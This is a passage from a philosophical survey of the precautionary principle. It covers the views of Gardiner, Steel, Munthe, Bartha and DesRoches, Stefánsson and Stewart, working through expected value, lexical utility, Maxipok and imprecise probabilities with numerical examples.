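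Gardiner's practical advice is more modest than his rule might suggest. He recommends immediately making energy savings that would pay for themselves, such as replacing inefficient cars and appliances, and soon afterwards taking cheap measures to cut emissions. Neither recommendation requires a precautionary principle, because the savings pay for themselves and expected value supports the cheap measures even if they only slightly reduce the chance of catastrophe. Beyond these steps, Gardiner finds it difficult to say how people should balance present needs against future ones.

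Gardiner also argues that critics of his principle are often disputing whether its conditions hold. Sunstein does this in his objection about climate change, which concerns how much people would have to give up. The principle helps by focusing attention on that question, although anyone calculating expected value would have to ask it too.

### How likely is a realistic threat?

The remaining defense is that the principle works without probabilities. Economists such as Richard Musgrave argued against Rawls that only infinitely risk-averse people would follow maximin. Sunstein rejects this objection because it assumes that people have probabilities to work with. He thinks that regulators sometimes have none, for instance early in a pandemic or when a technology is new, though he considers such cases rare. Regulators could then use Gardiner's principle to reach a decision when they can't calculate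 expected value.

The requirement that threats be realistic complicates this defense. As Sunstein notes, people who can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic must know something about its probability. Suppose a threat counts as realistic only if its probability is at least 10 in a million. In the first version of the example, the probability of every realistic threat is then above the break-even point of 5 in a million. Expected value always favors the precaution against such threats, even when nobody knows their exact probabilities, so the principle is redundant.

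Regulators can already reason in this way. In one of Sunstein's examples, a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. Nobody knows how likely each value in that range is, but the regulation is clearly worthwhile. This reasoning works best for cheap precautions against catastrophe, because a cheaper precaution has a lower break-even probability. Gardiner therefore makes his principle more plausible by limiting it to cheap precautions, but he also makes it more likely to duplicate expected-value reasoning.

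A defender can avoid this result by separating what is realistic from what is probable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Resnik allows that a threat may be plausible even if people think it almost impossible. Scientists might understand how a catastrophe could happen without being able to say that its chance is above 5 in a million, or any other figure. No one could then calculate the precaution's expected value without guessing the probability, but the precaution would still be justified under Gardiner's principle, so the principle would have substance by the test set out at the start.

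The only remaining reason to call the principle trivial in these cases is that its verdict is obvious. Hardly anyone would refuse to give up 5 to be sure of avoiding a possible loss of 1,000,000. But a regulator who insisted on a justified probability before spending anything would refuse, and the record of delay suggests that some regulators do reason this way. If they followed the principle, they would take the precaution, whereas the weak version doesn't settle what they should do. However, the principle gives this guidance only when the precaution is cheap and certain to work, and regulators rarely have such an option when people disagree about what to do.

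## Does requiring consistent, proportionate precautions escape the dilemma?

Gardiner avoided incoherence by limiting the principle to cases where the precaution requires little sacrifice and is certain to work. Steel wants a principle that also covers precautions requiring substantial sacrifice. He has in mind decisions that weigh a short-term gain, often for somebody influential, against a harm that is uncertain or distant in space or time. He lets people adapt the principle to each case, and then tests the precaution it recommends.

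Steel uses "version" of the principle to mean any rule that specifies a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy. One of his examples bans an activity that might cause irreversible harm. Another requires people to replace the activity, if feasible, once there is some scientific evidence that it will cause such harm. He doesn't think a single version suits every case.

Whatever the version, the remedy has to be proportionate, which Steel defines with two requirements. Consistency means that the version that justifies a remedy must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means that people should prefer the least costly of the consistent remedies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports his method for choosing the harm and knowledge conditions. Together these give the following procedure:

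1. Set a safety target, and count any failure to meet it as the harm.
2. Choose the least demanding knowledge condition that still allows the version to be consistent.
3. List the remedies that would meet the target.
4. Discard every remedy that the same version recommends against.
5. Choose the least costly remedy that is left.

The meta-precautionary principle applies throughout, so uncertainty must not be allowed to stall any of these steps.

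### A carbon tax, step by step

Steel uses climate change as one of his cases. Under a version of the principle he favors, people should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if it could lead to catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism. He argues that burning fossil fuels meets the harm condition because many millions of people could suffer severely, and the knowledge condition because scientists understand how carbon dioxide warms the planet.

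A weaker knowledge condition would not work. If the mere possibility of catastrophe were enough to justify precautions, Manson's far-fetched chain of events from emission cuts to nuclear war would also count against the cuts.

Suppose the proposed remedy is a carbon tax high enough to meet the target. The tax fails the consistency test if it could itself plausibly lead to catastrophe, but Steel thinks there is little basis for saying it could. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Manson reports an estimate from the book that an effective tax would reduce world output by 1% to 3.5% by 2050. If the world economy would otherwise double by then, it would still grow by 93% at the higher cost (2 × 0.965 = 1.93). The tax therefore passes. If banning certain fuels would meet the same target at a cost of 5%, the tax would be preferable because it is more efficient. A token tax would be cheaper still,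 but it would miss the target.

Manson objects that Steel leaves "catastrophe" unclear, so nobody can tell how to compare a catastrophe for health with one for the economy. This matters for the consistency test because Steel calls climate change catastrophic based on the number of people it would harm, but judges the tax acceptable based on its effect on total output. If most of the cost fell on poor households, the tax might also severely harm many millions of people, in which case it would fail the test by the same standard. A government could try to prevent this by returning the revenue to those households. The test can therefore help improve a remedy as well as rule one out, but only if people apply the same definition of catastrophe to the tax as to the warming.

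Steel also complains that risk trade-off analysis, which studies the side effects of regulation, is biased because it looks only for harmful ones. Manson replies that this is the fault of its practitioners so far, not of the method. Steel's own consistency test is similarly one-sided. If the tax also made city air cleaner, this benefit would not count in the test, though it could count at the next step by reducing the net cost of the tax.

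### When the remedy fails the test

Boyer-Kassem mentions a more awkward case in *Le principe de précaution est-il bien raisonnable ?* (2016), in which a regulator bans a medicine because it might be dangerous, and patients then have to take another that might be dangerous too.

Suppose drugs A and B are the only treatments for an illness, and leaving patients untreated would be far worse than using either. A might kill 1,000 patients a year, but the only evidence for this is a plausible biological mechanism. B might kill 100, and some evidence from patients supports this. Patients currently take A, and the regulator is considering a switch to B. The table applies three versions of the principle to this choice.

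| Deaths a year that count as the harm | Evidence required | Drug A | Drug B | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | Plausible mechanism | Fails | Fails | None |
| 500 or more | Plausible mechanism | Fails | Passes | Switch to B |
| 50 or more | Some evidence from patients | Passes | Fails | Keep A |

If the limit is 50 deaths and a plausible mechanism is enough, this version recommends against A. But it also recommends against switching to B, so the switch fails the consistency test, and the version can't justify either switching or keeping A. Sunstein's strong principle would forbid both drugs. Steel's avoids that contradiction, but the regulator still has to choose and gets no advice.

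Steel accepts that the principle will sometimes justify nothing. His example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. He writes that if no version of the principle can consistently recommend a pre-emptive war in those circumstances, the principle can't justify the war. This limit is useful here because it stops people from invoking precaution to support a remedy as dangerous as the threat, but it is less useful to the regulator, who must choose one of the drugs.

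Steel also claims that his consistency requirement eliminates versions that ban everything. The philosopher Christian Munthe disputes this in *Precaution, bioethics and normative justification* (2015), pointing out that the requirement applies to remedies, not to versions of the principle. A version that banned everything would approve no remedies, but this would only make it useless in practice, like a rule against needlessly torturing unicorns. Munthe would add a separate requirement that versions must not systematically ban every option.

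The principle isn't trivial just because it provides no guidance in some cases, since it does provide guidance in others, such as the carbon tax. The objection is more serious the more often the harms on both sides meet the same conditions, and Sunstein thinks they usually do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that in the European Environment Agency's case studies, the possible harms from regulating and from not regulating were typically unequal. But the Agency chose cases where regulators had done too little, so its case studies can't show how common such an imbalance is.

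### Choosing the version that gives the wanted answer

A regulator who gets no advice from one version can try another. A version that raises the limit to 500 deaths favors switching to B, while one that keeps it at 50 but requires some evidence from patients favors A. Both versions are consistent, so a regulator who already prefers one of the drugs can find a version that supports it.

Munthe's general objection is that there are "innumerable ways" to set the harm and knowledge conditions. Remedies that are all proportionate in Steel's sense can therefore differ radically in what they require and cost.

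Steel's method for choosing the conditions leaves less freedom than this suggests. Once the regulator has set a safety target, the method selects the least demanding standard of evidence that works. Boyer-Kassem (2019) also notes, in *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, that an appendix to the book contains a uniqueness theorem about suitable versions. But somebody still has to set the target. In the drug example, a limit of 500 deaths leads to B, while the stricter limit of 50 leads to A, which might kill ten times as many people. This happens because the version with the stricter limit is consistent only if it requires more evidence, and the danger from A then no longer counts.

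Steel could reply that the meta-precautionary principle rules out this result, because the regulator would be ignoring a serious threat for lack of evidence. Whether it does depends on how strictly he reads the principle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uncertainty must not make a version inapplicable or lead to continual delay. The version that selects A meets both conditions. On a stricter reading, a regulator could never disregard a plausible and serious threat. Neither version with the limit of 50 would then help, and the regulator would have to raise the limit or do without advice.

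The consistency requirement does restrict people in another way. An opponent of the carbon tax can't demand proof that warming would be catastrophic while accepting speculation that the tax would be, because they have to apply the same version of the principle to both. Sunstein's evidence that people notice some dangers and overlook others suggests that the requirement would change some decisions.

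Lawmakers could also fix one version of the principle in advance so that regulators couldn't choose a convenient one. The philosopher Colin Klein follows Steel in treating the principle as a norm about other norms, and he expects the resulting laws to be coarser than people would hope. For example, a law that fixed the limit at 500 deaths would be hard to manipulate, but it would not apply to a drug certain to kill 400.

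### Does expected value come back in?

An obvious way to choose between the drugs is to ask how likely each danger is. Since A might kill ten times as many people as B, A is the better choice only if B's danger is more than ten times as likely to be real. If the chances are 2% for A and 50% for B, the expected deaths are 20 and 50, and the regulator should keep A. If A's chance is instead 10%, its expected deaths rise to 100, and the regulator should switch. If a defender adjusted the target until the principle gave these answers, the principle would be redundant, because comparing expected deaths already gives them.

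Steel does not rely on such figures. According to Boyer-Kassem, Steel takes scientific uncertainty to mean the lack of a model that tests have shown to predict well for the purpose at hand. This is a matter of degree, so the principle can apply even when someone has offered a probability based on a poorly tested model. To apply a version of the principle, a regulator has to judge whether the harm is bad enough and the evidence good enough, but doesn't have to multiply one by the other.

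Costs also play a different role in efficiency than in cost-benefit analysis. As Steel describes it, cost-benefit analysis justifies a precaution only if someone can show that its expected benefits outweigh its expected costs. Efficiency requires comparing the costs of different ways to meet the target, but not judging whether meeting it is worth the cost.

The carbon tax shows how this can lead to a different decision. Suppose the tax costs 3.5% of world output and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that would halve output. Counting only output, the break-even probability is 3.5/50, or 7%. If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, the expected loss without the tax is 2.5%, so maximizing expected value means rejecting the tax. Steel's version still requires the tax, because the catastrophe has a plausible mechanism and the tax is not itself catastrophic. The principle is not trivial here, because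 it gives a definite verdict that differs from the one based on expected value.

But the same version would require the tax even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a million, as long as the mechanism remained plausible. Steel's informal account of proportionality says that a precaution should match the plausibility and severity of the threat. Consistency and efficiency don't ensure this, because they set no limit on the cost of the cheapest adequate remedy unless that cost itself meets the harm condition. A defender could exclude very unlikely threats by requiring stronger evidence, but Steel's method favors the least demanding standard that works.

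Steel also distinguishes what the principle recommends from whether people should follow that recommendation in a given context. A government could therefore agree that the principle recommends the tax and still decide against it. This avoids an absurd policy, but the decision then depends on weighing the danger against the cost, and the principle provides no method for doing that.

Steel also disagrees with cost-benefit analysis about future harms. Analysts commonly discount these harms, so that at a rate of 5% a year, damage of $1 trillion a century from now counts as only about $7.6 billion today. Steel argues for impartiality between generations. He argues that when a plan needs several generations to carry it out in turn, a rational planner must ask whether the later ones would be willing to continue. Munthe objects that later generations might continue a plan even if earlier ones had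 discounted their interests, and that the argument doesn't cover harms after the plan ends. Even if Steel is right, people can calculate expected value without discounting, so impartiality between generations distinguishes his principle from a common form of cost-benefit analysis but not from expected-value reasoning.

### Why take precautions at all?

Steel justifies the principle with an argument from history. His premise is that people who have repeatedly made serious errors of one kind should look for a way to correct them. He argues that regulators have often delayed too long, while excessive precautions have been rare and mostly mild, such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin.

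Boyer-Kassem thinks that Steel convincingly avoids both halves of the dilemma but applies the principle more widely than his argument from historical cases allows. Those cases support a version about catastrophes to health or the environment, for use in public policy, where a plausible mechanism is enough evidence. But Steel also discusses pre-emptive war and riding a motorcycle without a helmet. Boyer-Kassem suggests that a similar argument might justify some personal precautions, since people who know they overestimate their driving ability have a reason to correct for it. He adds that applying Steel's principle requires value judgments, so it cannot be used as a ready-made rule.

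Munthe considers the book the best general philosophical treatment of precaution so far but thinks Steel's theory "hangs in the air normatively speaking". To call the past delays errors, Steel needs some view of which risks people should accept and for what benefits. He avoids developing one because he doesn't want to depend on controversial ethical theories.

This is a serious gap, because it affects whether the history supports anything more than expected value. If regulators were wrong to delay because the expected harm was greater than the cost of acting, they should have calculated expected value properly. If they were wrong for another reason, for example because companies had no right to expose people to the danger, Steel has to defend that reason. Such an ethical argument could also help a regulator decide between the two drugs, which consistency and efficiency alone can't do.

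Munthe has tried to provide the missing ethics. According to *The price of precaution and the ethics of risk*, most formulations of the precautionary principle share an ethical ideal about imposing risks. The "price of precaution" is what people give up to manage those risks. Under his requirement of precaution, set out in the slides *What determines the price of precaution?*, society has reason to prevent an activity that may do great harm unless somebody has shown that its risks are not too serious. "Great harm", "too serious" and "shown" must be defined so that together they lead to an ethically reasonable price.

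Munthe judges a decision by whether it was responsible given what people knew at the time, so a responsible decision may still turn out badly. He rejects absolute bans on risking particular outcomes because they could paralyse decision-making. He also thinks that people have a moral reason, though not an overriding one, to improve the evidence before they decide. The regulator might therefore pay for a study of drug A if the wait would do patients little harm. Maximising expected value could also justify the study if the result might change the decision, but Munthe's reason for it doesn't depend on an expected-value calculation.

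Munthe thinks that his approach and Steel's could be combined. Ethics would determine which version of the principle to use, and consistency and efficiency would then limit the remedies. This would answer the objection that people can choose whichever version suits them, provided that the ethics settled how much to sacrifice for precaution. But Munthe's theory allows both large and small sacrifices, depending on many factors, and leaves particular cases partly to the decision-maker's judgment. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concludes that people need "a policy that expresses a proper degree of precaution" rather than a precautionary principle. That policy would still have to specify how much certain harm from drug B to accept in order to avoid a larger but less certain harm from drug A.

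## Can avoiding catastrophe come first without making every other value idle?

In Munthe's view, how much people should sacrifice for precaution is partly a matter of judgment. A simpler answer is that they should sacrifice whatever it takes to make a catastrophe less likely, and consult other values only when the options are equally safe. Philosophers call this lexical priority because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only to order words that share the first. Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches built a version of the precautionary principle on this idea in 2021, and Steel and Bartha developed it further in 2023.

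### Two utilities for each outcome

Standard theory measures how good an outcome is with a single number. The lexical model uses two. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, sets out the simplest form. The first number is −1 if the outcome is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The second is an ordinary utility, which covers all the other costs and benefits. To compare two options, a decision maker takes these steps:

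1. Average the first numbers of each option's possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Since every first number is −1 or 0, the result is just minus the chance of catastrophe.
2. Choose the option with the higher average, which is the one less likely to end in catastrophe.
3. If the averages are exactly equal, choose the option with the higher expected ordinary utility.

Suppose option A has a 1.0% chance of catastrophe and option B a 0.9% chance, but A is far better in every other way.

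| | Chance of catastrophe | First average | Expected ordinary utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0% | −0.010 | 100 |
| B | 0.9% | −0.009 | 1 |

B wins at the second step, so the last column never matters. Raising A's ordinary utility from 100 to a million would change nothing.

Expected value measures the catastrophe on the same scale as everything else. If the catastrophe counts as a loss of C, the expected values are 100 − 0.01C for A and 1 − 0.009C for B, so A is better whenever C is below 99,000. For any larger C, a big enough ordinary advantage would still make A better. Under the lexical model no ordinary advantage is big enough, so the model gives verdicts that expected value does not.

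Smith (2025) explains in *How to Model Lexical Priority* why keeping one number and making catastrophe infinitely bad fails. A doctor has three drugs that would each cure a fatal disease, but the first has a 20% chance of killing the patient, the second a 1% chance, and the third a one-in-100-million chance. If death is infinitely bad, all three drugs have an expected utility of minus infinity, and the doctor may choose any of them. With two numbers, the drugs' averages on the first number are −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001, so the doctor has to choose the third.

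The same feature answers Sunstein's objection. Emissions might lead to a catastrophe, and so might deep cuts in emissions. Under the lexical model, we choose whichever is less likely to lead to one, so the model doesn't forbid both. Nor does it always require exact probabilities. A regulator using it can choose between two reactor designs knowing only which is more likely to melt down, while a regulator who follows expected value may also need to know how much more likely.

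### The assumption it gives up

The model satisfies every axiom of expected utility theory except continuity. Suppose someone ranks an excellent outcome above a good one and a good one above a catastrophe. Under the continuity axiom, some gamble between the excellent outcome and the catastrophe must be exactly as attractive to this person as the good outcome for certain. If good counts as 0, excellent as 1 and catastrophe as −99, that gamble has a 99% chance of the excellent outcome and a 1% chance of catastrophe, because 0.99 − 0.01 × 99 = 0.

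In the lexical model there is no such gamble. If the probability of the excellent outcome is 99%, or even 99.9999%, some chance of catastrophe remains, so the good outcome ranks higher. The excellent outcome ranks higher only at 100%, so the preference reverses without passing through indifference.

Giving up continuity also means giving up the Archimedean condition, on which Peterson's second theorem depends. Stefánsson's chain from X to Z to Y is no longer a problem, because no gain at any step makes up for the added risk, and the ranking stays transitive. Steel accepted that a defender must reject some principle of standard theory, and continuity could be that principle.

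Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023) point out in *Reasonable precaution or unjust discrimination?* that someone with two-level utilities doesn't need a separate precautionary principle, because maximizing expected utility on the first level and then on the second already leads to precaution. Sunstein and Peterson, however, recommend expected value to people whose utilities are on a single scale, and the lexical model differs from that approach on A and B. So the principle isn't redundant, as a critic might conclude. The disagreement is now about what people should value rather than how they should choose, so the two-level ranking needs an ethical defense.

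### Ordinary values with nothing to do

But the second number only breaks ties, and exact ties are rare. If B's chance of catastrophe were 0.9999999% instead of 0.9%, B would still rank first. Almost any two policies differ at least slightly in their chance of catastrophe, so prosperity, health effects short of catastrophe, and everything else people want from a policy would hardly ever affect the choice.

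Smith gives the example of driving to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache. Many people would do this, although the drive might kill somebody. If preventing deaths has lexical priority over preventing headaches, they should stay at home, no matter how many friends have headaches.

Stefánsson's example is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that CERN switched on near Geneva in 2008. Some critics, including the biochemist Otto Rössler, feared it would create a black hole and destroy humanity. Opponents went to the European Court of Human Rights to stop the project. CERN's safety review found no danger, because nature had already produced such collisions many times. Stefánsson thinks CERN was right to go ahead but could not have been 100% certain that Rössler was wrong. Under the lexical model, any doubt would have been enough reason to cancel the experiment,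 whatever physicists hoped to learn from it.

The problem remains even if humanity might also die out after CERN cancels the experiment. The model would then compare the two chances of extinction, and even the smallest difference between them would decide the matter.

A partial reply is that the model concerns the long-run risk of catastrophe. Prosperity might reduce that risk, for instance by paying for vaccine research, so A's ordinary advantage could count in its favor, but only to the extent that it reduced the risk. A concert hall that made nobody safer would still have no weight against even the tiniest risk of catastrophe.

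### Letting trade-offs back in

Bartha and DesRoches acknowledge that their model can look absolutist but think they can justify this. They and Steel also allow several kinds of trade-off.

When no option could lead to catastrophe, all the first numbers are 0 and the model reduces to ordinary expected utility. This case would rarely arise if models had to include every remote possibility, but Steel and Bartha observe that models simplify reality and "often assume that some unlikely yet possible events will not occur". Someone choosing where to build a library, for example, would leave extinction out of the model.

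Catastrophes can also be weighed against each other. In Steel and Bartha's version, several equally bad catastrophes may happen together, and people should minimize the expected number of them. Suppose one policy has a 10% chance of causing one catastrophe, and another has a 4% chance of causing three at once. The expected numbers are 0.10 and 0.12, so the first policy is better, even though it is more likely to cause at least one catastrophe. People should minimize the probability of catastrophe, rather than the expected number, only for what Steel and Bartha call terminal catastrophes, such as extinction, after which nothing makes any difference.

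Bartha and DesRoches also allow risks of a lesser harm to count against a greater one if those risks accumulate "in a clearly foreseeable way to be comparable" to it. If a lockdown would foreseeably ruin enough livelihoods to be as harmful as the epidemic it was meant to stop, the government could weigh the two harms against each other.

Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne generalize the model so that people can rank different kinds of catastrophe or put them on the same level. In one of their cases, from 2016, former French president Nicolas Sarkozy appealed to the precautionary principle when he proposed detaining several hundred people whom the intelligence service considered dangerous. The justice minister objected that this would undermine the presumption of innocence. Some people would regard locking up an unconvicted suspect as an ethical catastrophe in its own right.

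Suppose that detaining 300 suspects would lower the chance of a terrorist attack from 3% to 1%. If attacks rank above wrongful detention, the government should detain the suspects, even if there were 30,000 of them. If wrongful detention ranks above attacks, it should leave them free even if an attack were certain. If the two are on the same level, the government must decide how many detentions count as much as one attack. If the number is 1,000, the policy prevents the equivalent of 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 detentions but requires 300, so the government should reject it.

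Under that last ranking, the calculation is ordinary expected value applied to catastrophes. The model differs from expected value only where it rules out trade-offs, and each trade-off that Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne restore makes the two agree in more cases. They don't say which ranking is right. They take people's judgments as given and work out what follows, so the model can't help a government that hasn't settled how to rank attacks and detentions.

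### Where does catastrophe begin?

None of this restores trade-offs between a catastrophe and an ordinary gain, so the model needs a line between the two. Stefánsson objects that this line leads to extreme sensitivity, circular choices or paralysis.

Suppose a government facing an epidemic would regard 10,000 patients in intensive care as catastrophic. All its health advisers agree that without a lockdown there would be at most 9,999, and its economic advisers expect large gains from staying open. The government is about to decide that the gains are worth it when an expert known for being contrary for the sake of it predicts 10,000. Nobody trusts him much, but he might be right. According to the model, no economic gain could now justify staying open.

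It is hard to believe that one more patient could matter so much. The best explanation Stefánsson can find is that society might have exactly 9,999 intensive-care places, so doctors would have to turn one patient away. Each patient's chance of missing out would then be 1 in 10,000 on average. Turning someone away may be tragic, but it hardly explains why money can make up for the risk of 9,999 patients but not 10,000.

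The natural response is that the line between acceptable outcomes and catastrophes is vague, like the line between being bald and not being bald. One more patient never turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe, though 20,000 patients clearly would be one. But there could be a series of policies in which each leads to one more patient than the policy before it and to enough extra wealth to make up for that patient. Each policy is then better than the one before it, yet the first is better than the last, because the last leads to 20,000 patients. The ranking is therefore circular, which is awkward for a model that its authors recommend partly because it is transitive.

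A defender could say that somewhere along the row it is unclear which of two neighboring policies people should choose. If both are permissible, people may still choose their way around the circle. If neither is, the government is paralyzed whenever those two policies are the only ones available, and paralysis was the problem the model was supposed to solve.

The first of these results seems the least bad. Laws draw sharp lines all the time, and a driver can break a speed limit by one kilometer an hour. But the fine for doing so is limited, whereas the extra patient outweighs any gain. A defender could limit the effect, so that crossing the line counted as a very large loss that a big enough gain could make up for. The model would then satisfy continuity, but it would be expected value with a sudden drop at 10,000 patients, which would make the precautionary principle redundant.

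Stewart also remarks that drawing a substantive line of this kind requires strong assumptions about measurement. This is uncomfortable for Steel, who complained that Peterson's theorem relied on measurements that decision makers don't have.

Stefánsson grants that some catastrophes may have a sharp threshold. Extinction, the collapse of an ecosystem and a tipping point in the climate either happen or don't, and human extinction may differ in kind from near-extinction. But a referee for his paper suggested that extinction comes down to how many people ever live, which is a matter of degree.

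### How small a risk can people ignore?

Even if extinction is a clear line, the collider case shows that the model also needs a threshold below which risks don't count. Lawyers call such risks *de minimis*. If the threshold were a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, CERN could have dismissed Rössler's warning and judged the experiment on its ordinary merits.

The sensitivity then returns at the new limit. Suppose Rössler's argument had raised CERN's estimate of the chance of a black hole to 0.99 in a million. If a second professor had then agreed with him and raised the estimate to 1.01 in a million, CERN would have had to abandon the experiment, no matter how valuable it was. A vague limit leads to the same circles or paralysis as before.

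Ignoring small differences in risk, rather than small risks, works no better, because it can make preferences circular even when the limit is precise. Suppose three options have a 0.9%, 1.0% and 1.1% chance of catastrophe and ordinary utilities of 1, 100 and 200, and people ignore differences in risk below 0.15 percentage points. The second option then beats the first and the third beats the second, but the first beats the third because their risks differ by 0.2 points, which is too much to ignore.

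A fixed limit avoids the circle but gives some risks too little weight. If two experiments were identical except that one carried a 0.5-in-a-million chance of extinction, the model would rank them equally. It would need an extra clause to rank the safe one higher.

Smith proposes that people may ignore a risk if the outcome would be sufficiently abnormal, rather than sufficiently improbable. Stefánsson replies that Smith's measure of abnormality is precise enough for the same problem to arise, since an outcome only slightly more normal than another could fall on the other side of the limit. He and Björn Lundgren have since raised three further objections, which Smith tries to answer in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. The proposal may well lead to better judgments about remote dangers, but it still relies on a cut-off.

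Bartha, DesRoches and Steel do not seem to have published a reply to Stefánsson. He suspects they would accept the sharp jump in a case like the collider. He also thinks such results might be an inherent drawback of precautionary reasoning, which the lexical model describes accurately.

### A useful approximation?

Their main justification for the model is practical. Bartha and DesRoches mention decisions where the stakes are high and the utilities and probabilities are too indeterminate for standard theory. They add that people's preferences may be discontinuous "given the realistic range of utilities and probabilities", even if they would accept a trade-off outside that range. Steel and Bartha write that the model may be a "sufficiently good approximation" even if it is not quite right in theory. Stefánsson largely accepts this. He admits that his own examples assume unrealistically exact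 predictions, and that the model may often lead to better results than trying to calculate with numbers nobody has.

A and B show how good the approximation can be. Suppose that no two options differ by more than 100 in ordinary utility, and that their chances of catastrophe are either equal or at least 0.1 percentage points apart. Then anyone who counts a catastrophe as a loss of more than 100 ÷ 0.001 = 100,000 will make the same choices as someone who follows the lexical model. They don't have to settle on an exact figure, since 200,000 and 5 billion lead to the same choices.

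Within that range, the model is redundant for people who already give catastrophe such a weight, though it can still help them make the right choice without estimating C. Outside the range, where the gains are very large or the differences in risk very small, the model and expected value lead to different choices. If the model is only an approximation, people should stop using it in these cases. A defender who thinks it is still correct there has to hold that no ordinary gain could be worth the added risk.

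### Maxipok

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a similar rule, Maxipok, for people who want to improve humanity's long-term future. Under this rule, they would maximize the probability of an "OK" outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe wipes out humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. According to Stefánsson, the lexical model implies Maxipok if the catastrophe in question is extinction.

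One can defend Maxipok without giving safety unlimited, or lexical, priority, however. Suppose that every future without an existential catastrophe is worth about the same enormous amount, V, and every other future is worth about nothing. The expected value of a policy is then roughly V times the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, so the policy that maximizes that probability also maximizes expected value, which makes Maxipok redundant. Other values hardly affect the choice because the futures without a catastrophe differ so little in value.

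In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that an exclusive focus on existential risk would be justified if likely futures were all either very good or nearly worthless. They reject that assumption and argue that many actions can greatly affect the long-term future in other ways. Their main example, in the summary *Against Maxipok*, is that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become locked in during the coming century, and people may be able to influence whether that happens, when, and what gets locked in.

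Suppose that humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and that futures without one are worth 50 on average. One policy would raise the chance to 91%, for an expected value of 0.91 × 50 = 45.5. Another would leave the chance at 90% but improve institutions and raise the average value to 60, for an expected value of 0.90 × 60 = 54. Maxipok and the lexical model both select the first policy.

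This argument won't persuade anyone who thinks preventing extinction has absolute moral priority, because it relies on comparing the two policies by expected value. But it removes the easiest reason for acting as if safety had that priority, which was that nothing else could make much difference.

A supporter of Maxipok might reply that locking in bad institutions would itself be an existential catastrophe, since Bostrom's definition includes a permanent loss of potential. The rule would then cover bad institutions, but if futures vary by degrees, someone has to decide how much lost potential counts as a catastrophe. This raises the problem of the 10,000th patient on a larger scale. A future worth 30 might count as a catastrophe while one worth 31 did not, and no improvement within either group could outweigh the smallest change in the chance of crossing that line.

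Bostrom may not have meant the rule so strictly. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's version of *Against Maxipok* quotes him calling it at best "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion". The commenter suggests that MacAskill and Assadi are attacking a stronger claim, that nearly everyone with impartial aims should be guided by Maxipok. As a rule of thumb, Maxipok leaves room for the better institutions, but people then need another way to tell when to set it aside.

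## Can precaution apply only where probabilities are imprecise, or as aversion to risk?

Under the lexical model, no ordinary gain can make up for an added risk of catastrophe. Two other approaches allow such trade-offs and still leave room for precaution. One treats precaution as a way of choosing when nobody can justify a precise probability. The other treats it as an attitude to risk that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, even when everybody agrees on the probabilities.

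One example will serve for both. An activity yields 100 if all goes well and −10,000 if it ends in catastrophe, while the precaution of giving it up yields 0. If p is the probability of catastrophe, the activity's expected value is

100(1 − p) − 10,000p = 100 − 10,100p.

This is zero when p is 100/10,100, so the break-even probability is about 0.99%.

### A range of probabilities

Suppose several scientific models seem plausible and put the chance of catastrophe anywhere from 0.1% to 5%. The philosopher Lara Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, points out that climate scientists whose models disagree generally report the whole range rather than average the figures. Decision theorists call such a set of probability assignments imprecise probabilities. In this example, the activity's expected value runs from 89.9 at the lowest probability of catastrophe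 to −405 at the highest.

Stewart suggests a rule for such cases that has two steps:

1. Keep every option that has the highest expected value on at least one probability in the range. The philosopher Isaac Levi called these options E-admissible.
2. Work out the lowest expected value that each remaining option has anywhere in the range, and choose the option whose lowest value is highest. This second step is known as Gamma-maximin.

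The activity is best at 0.1% and the precaution is best at 5%, so both pass the first step. In the second step, the activity's lowest value is −405 and the precaution's is 0, so the rule selects the precaution.

Levi and others had already studied this combination, partly because critics found the first step too permissive on its own. In this case, the first step alone would let a regulator choose either option. Stewart is interested in the order of the steps. His theorems show that trade-offs and precaution conflict when people apply both at once, but this rule applies them one after the other. The lexical model also applies them in sequence, but puts avoiding catastrophe first.

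Gamma-maximin becomes expected value if the range shrinks to a single probability, and ordinary maximin if nobody can exclude any probability. Bartha and DesRoches refused to read the precautionary principle as maximin because they saw nothing in common between maximin and standard decision theory. Stewart thinks Gamma-maximin may be the connection they were looking for.

In this example, Gamma-maximin would have selected the precaution even without the first step. The first step makes a difference when a safe option is not the best at any feasible probability. Suppose two treatments rest on rival theories of a disease, and each would save 100 people if its theory is right and nobody if it is wrong. A third treatment would save 40 people either way. If nobody knows anything about which theory is right, Gamma-maximin selects the third, because its lowest expected value is 40 and the others'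 is 0. But whatever the true probability is, one of the first two treatments has an expected value of at least 50, so the two-step rule eliminates the third. A cautious doctor might well regret this. Stewart defends the first step by saying that it requires every acceptable option to pass a trade-off test on at least one feasible probability, which is a modest requirement when uncertainty is deep.

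The rule has substance by the test set out at the start, since it selects an option where nobody has a justified probability for calculating expected value. It can also disagree with a calculation that uses the midpoint of the range. Both favor the precaution here, where the midpoint is 2.55%. But if the models' estimates ranged from 0.1% to 1.5%, the midpoint would be 0.8% and the activity would have an expected value of 19.2. The two-step rule would still select the precaution, because at 1.5% the activity's expected value is −51.5.

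### Extra weight for worse outcomes

Now suppose everyone agrees that the chance of catastrophe is exactly 0.5%. The activity has an expected value of 49.5, so the two-step rule selects it. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that a reasonable person could still refuse it.

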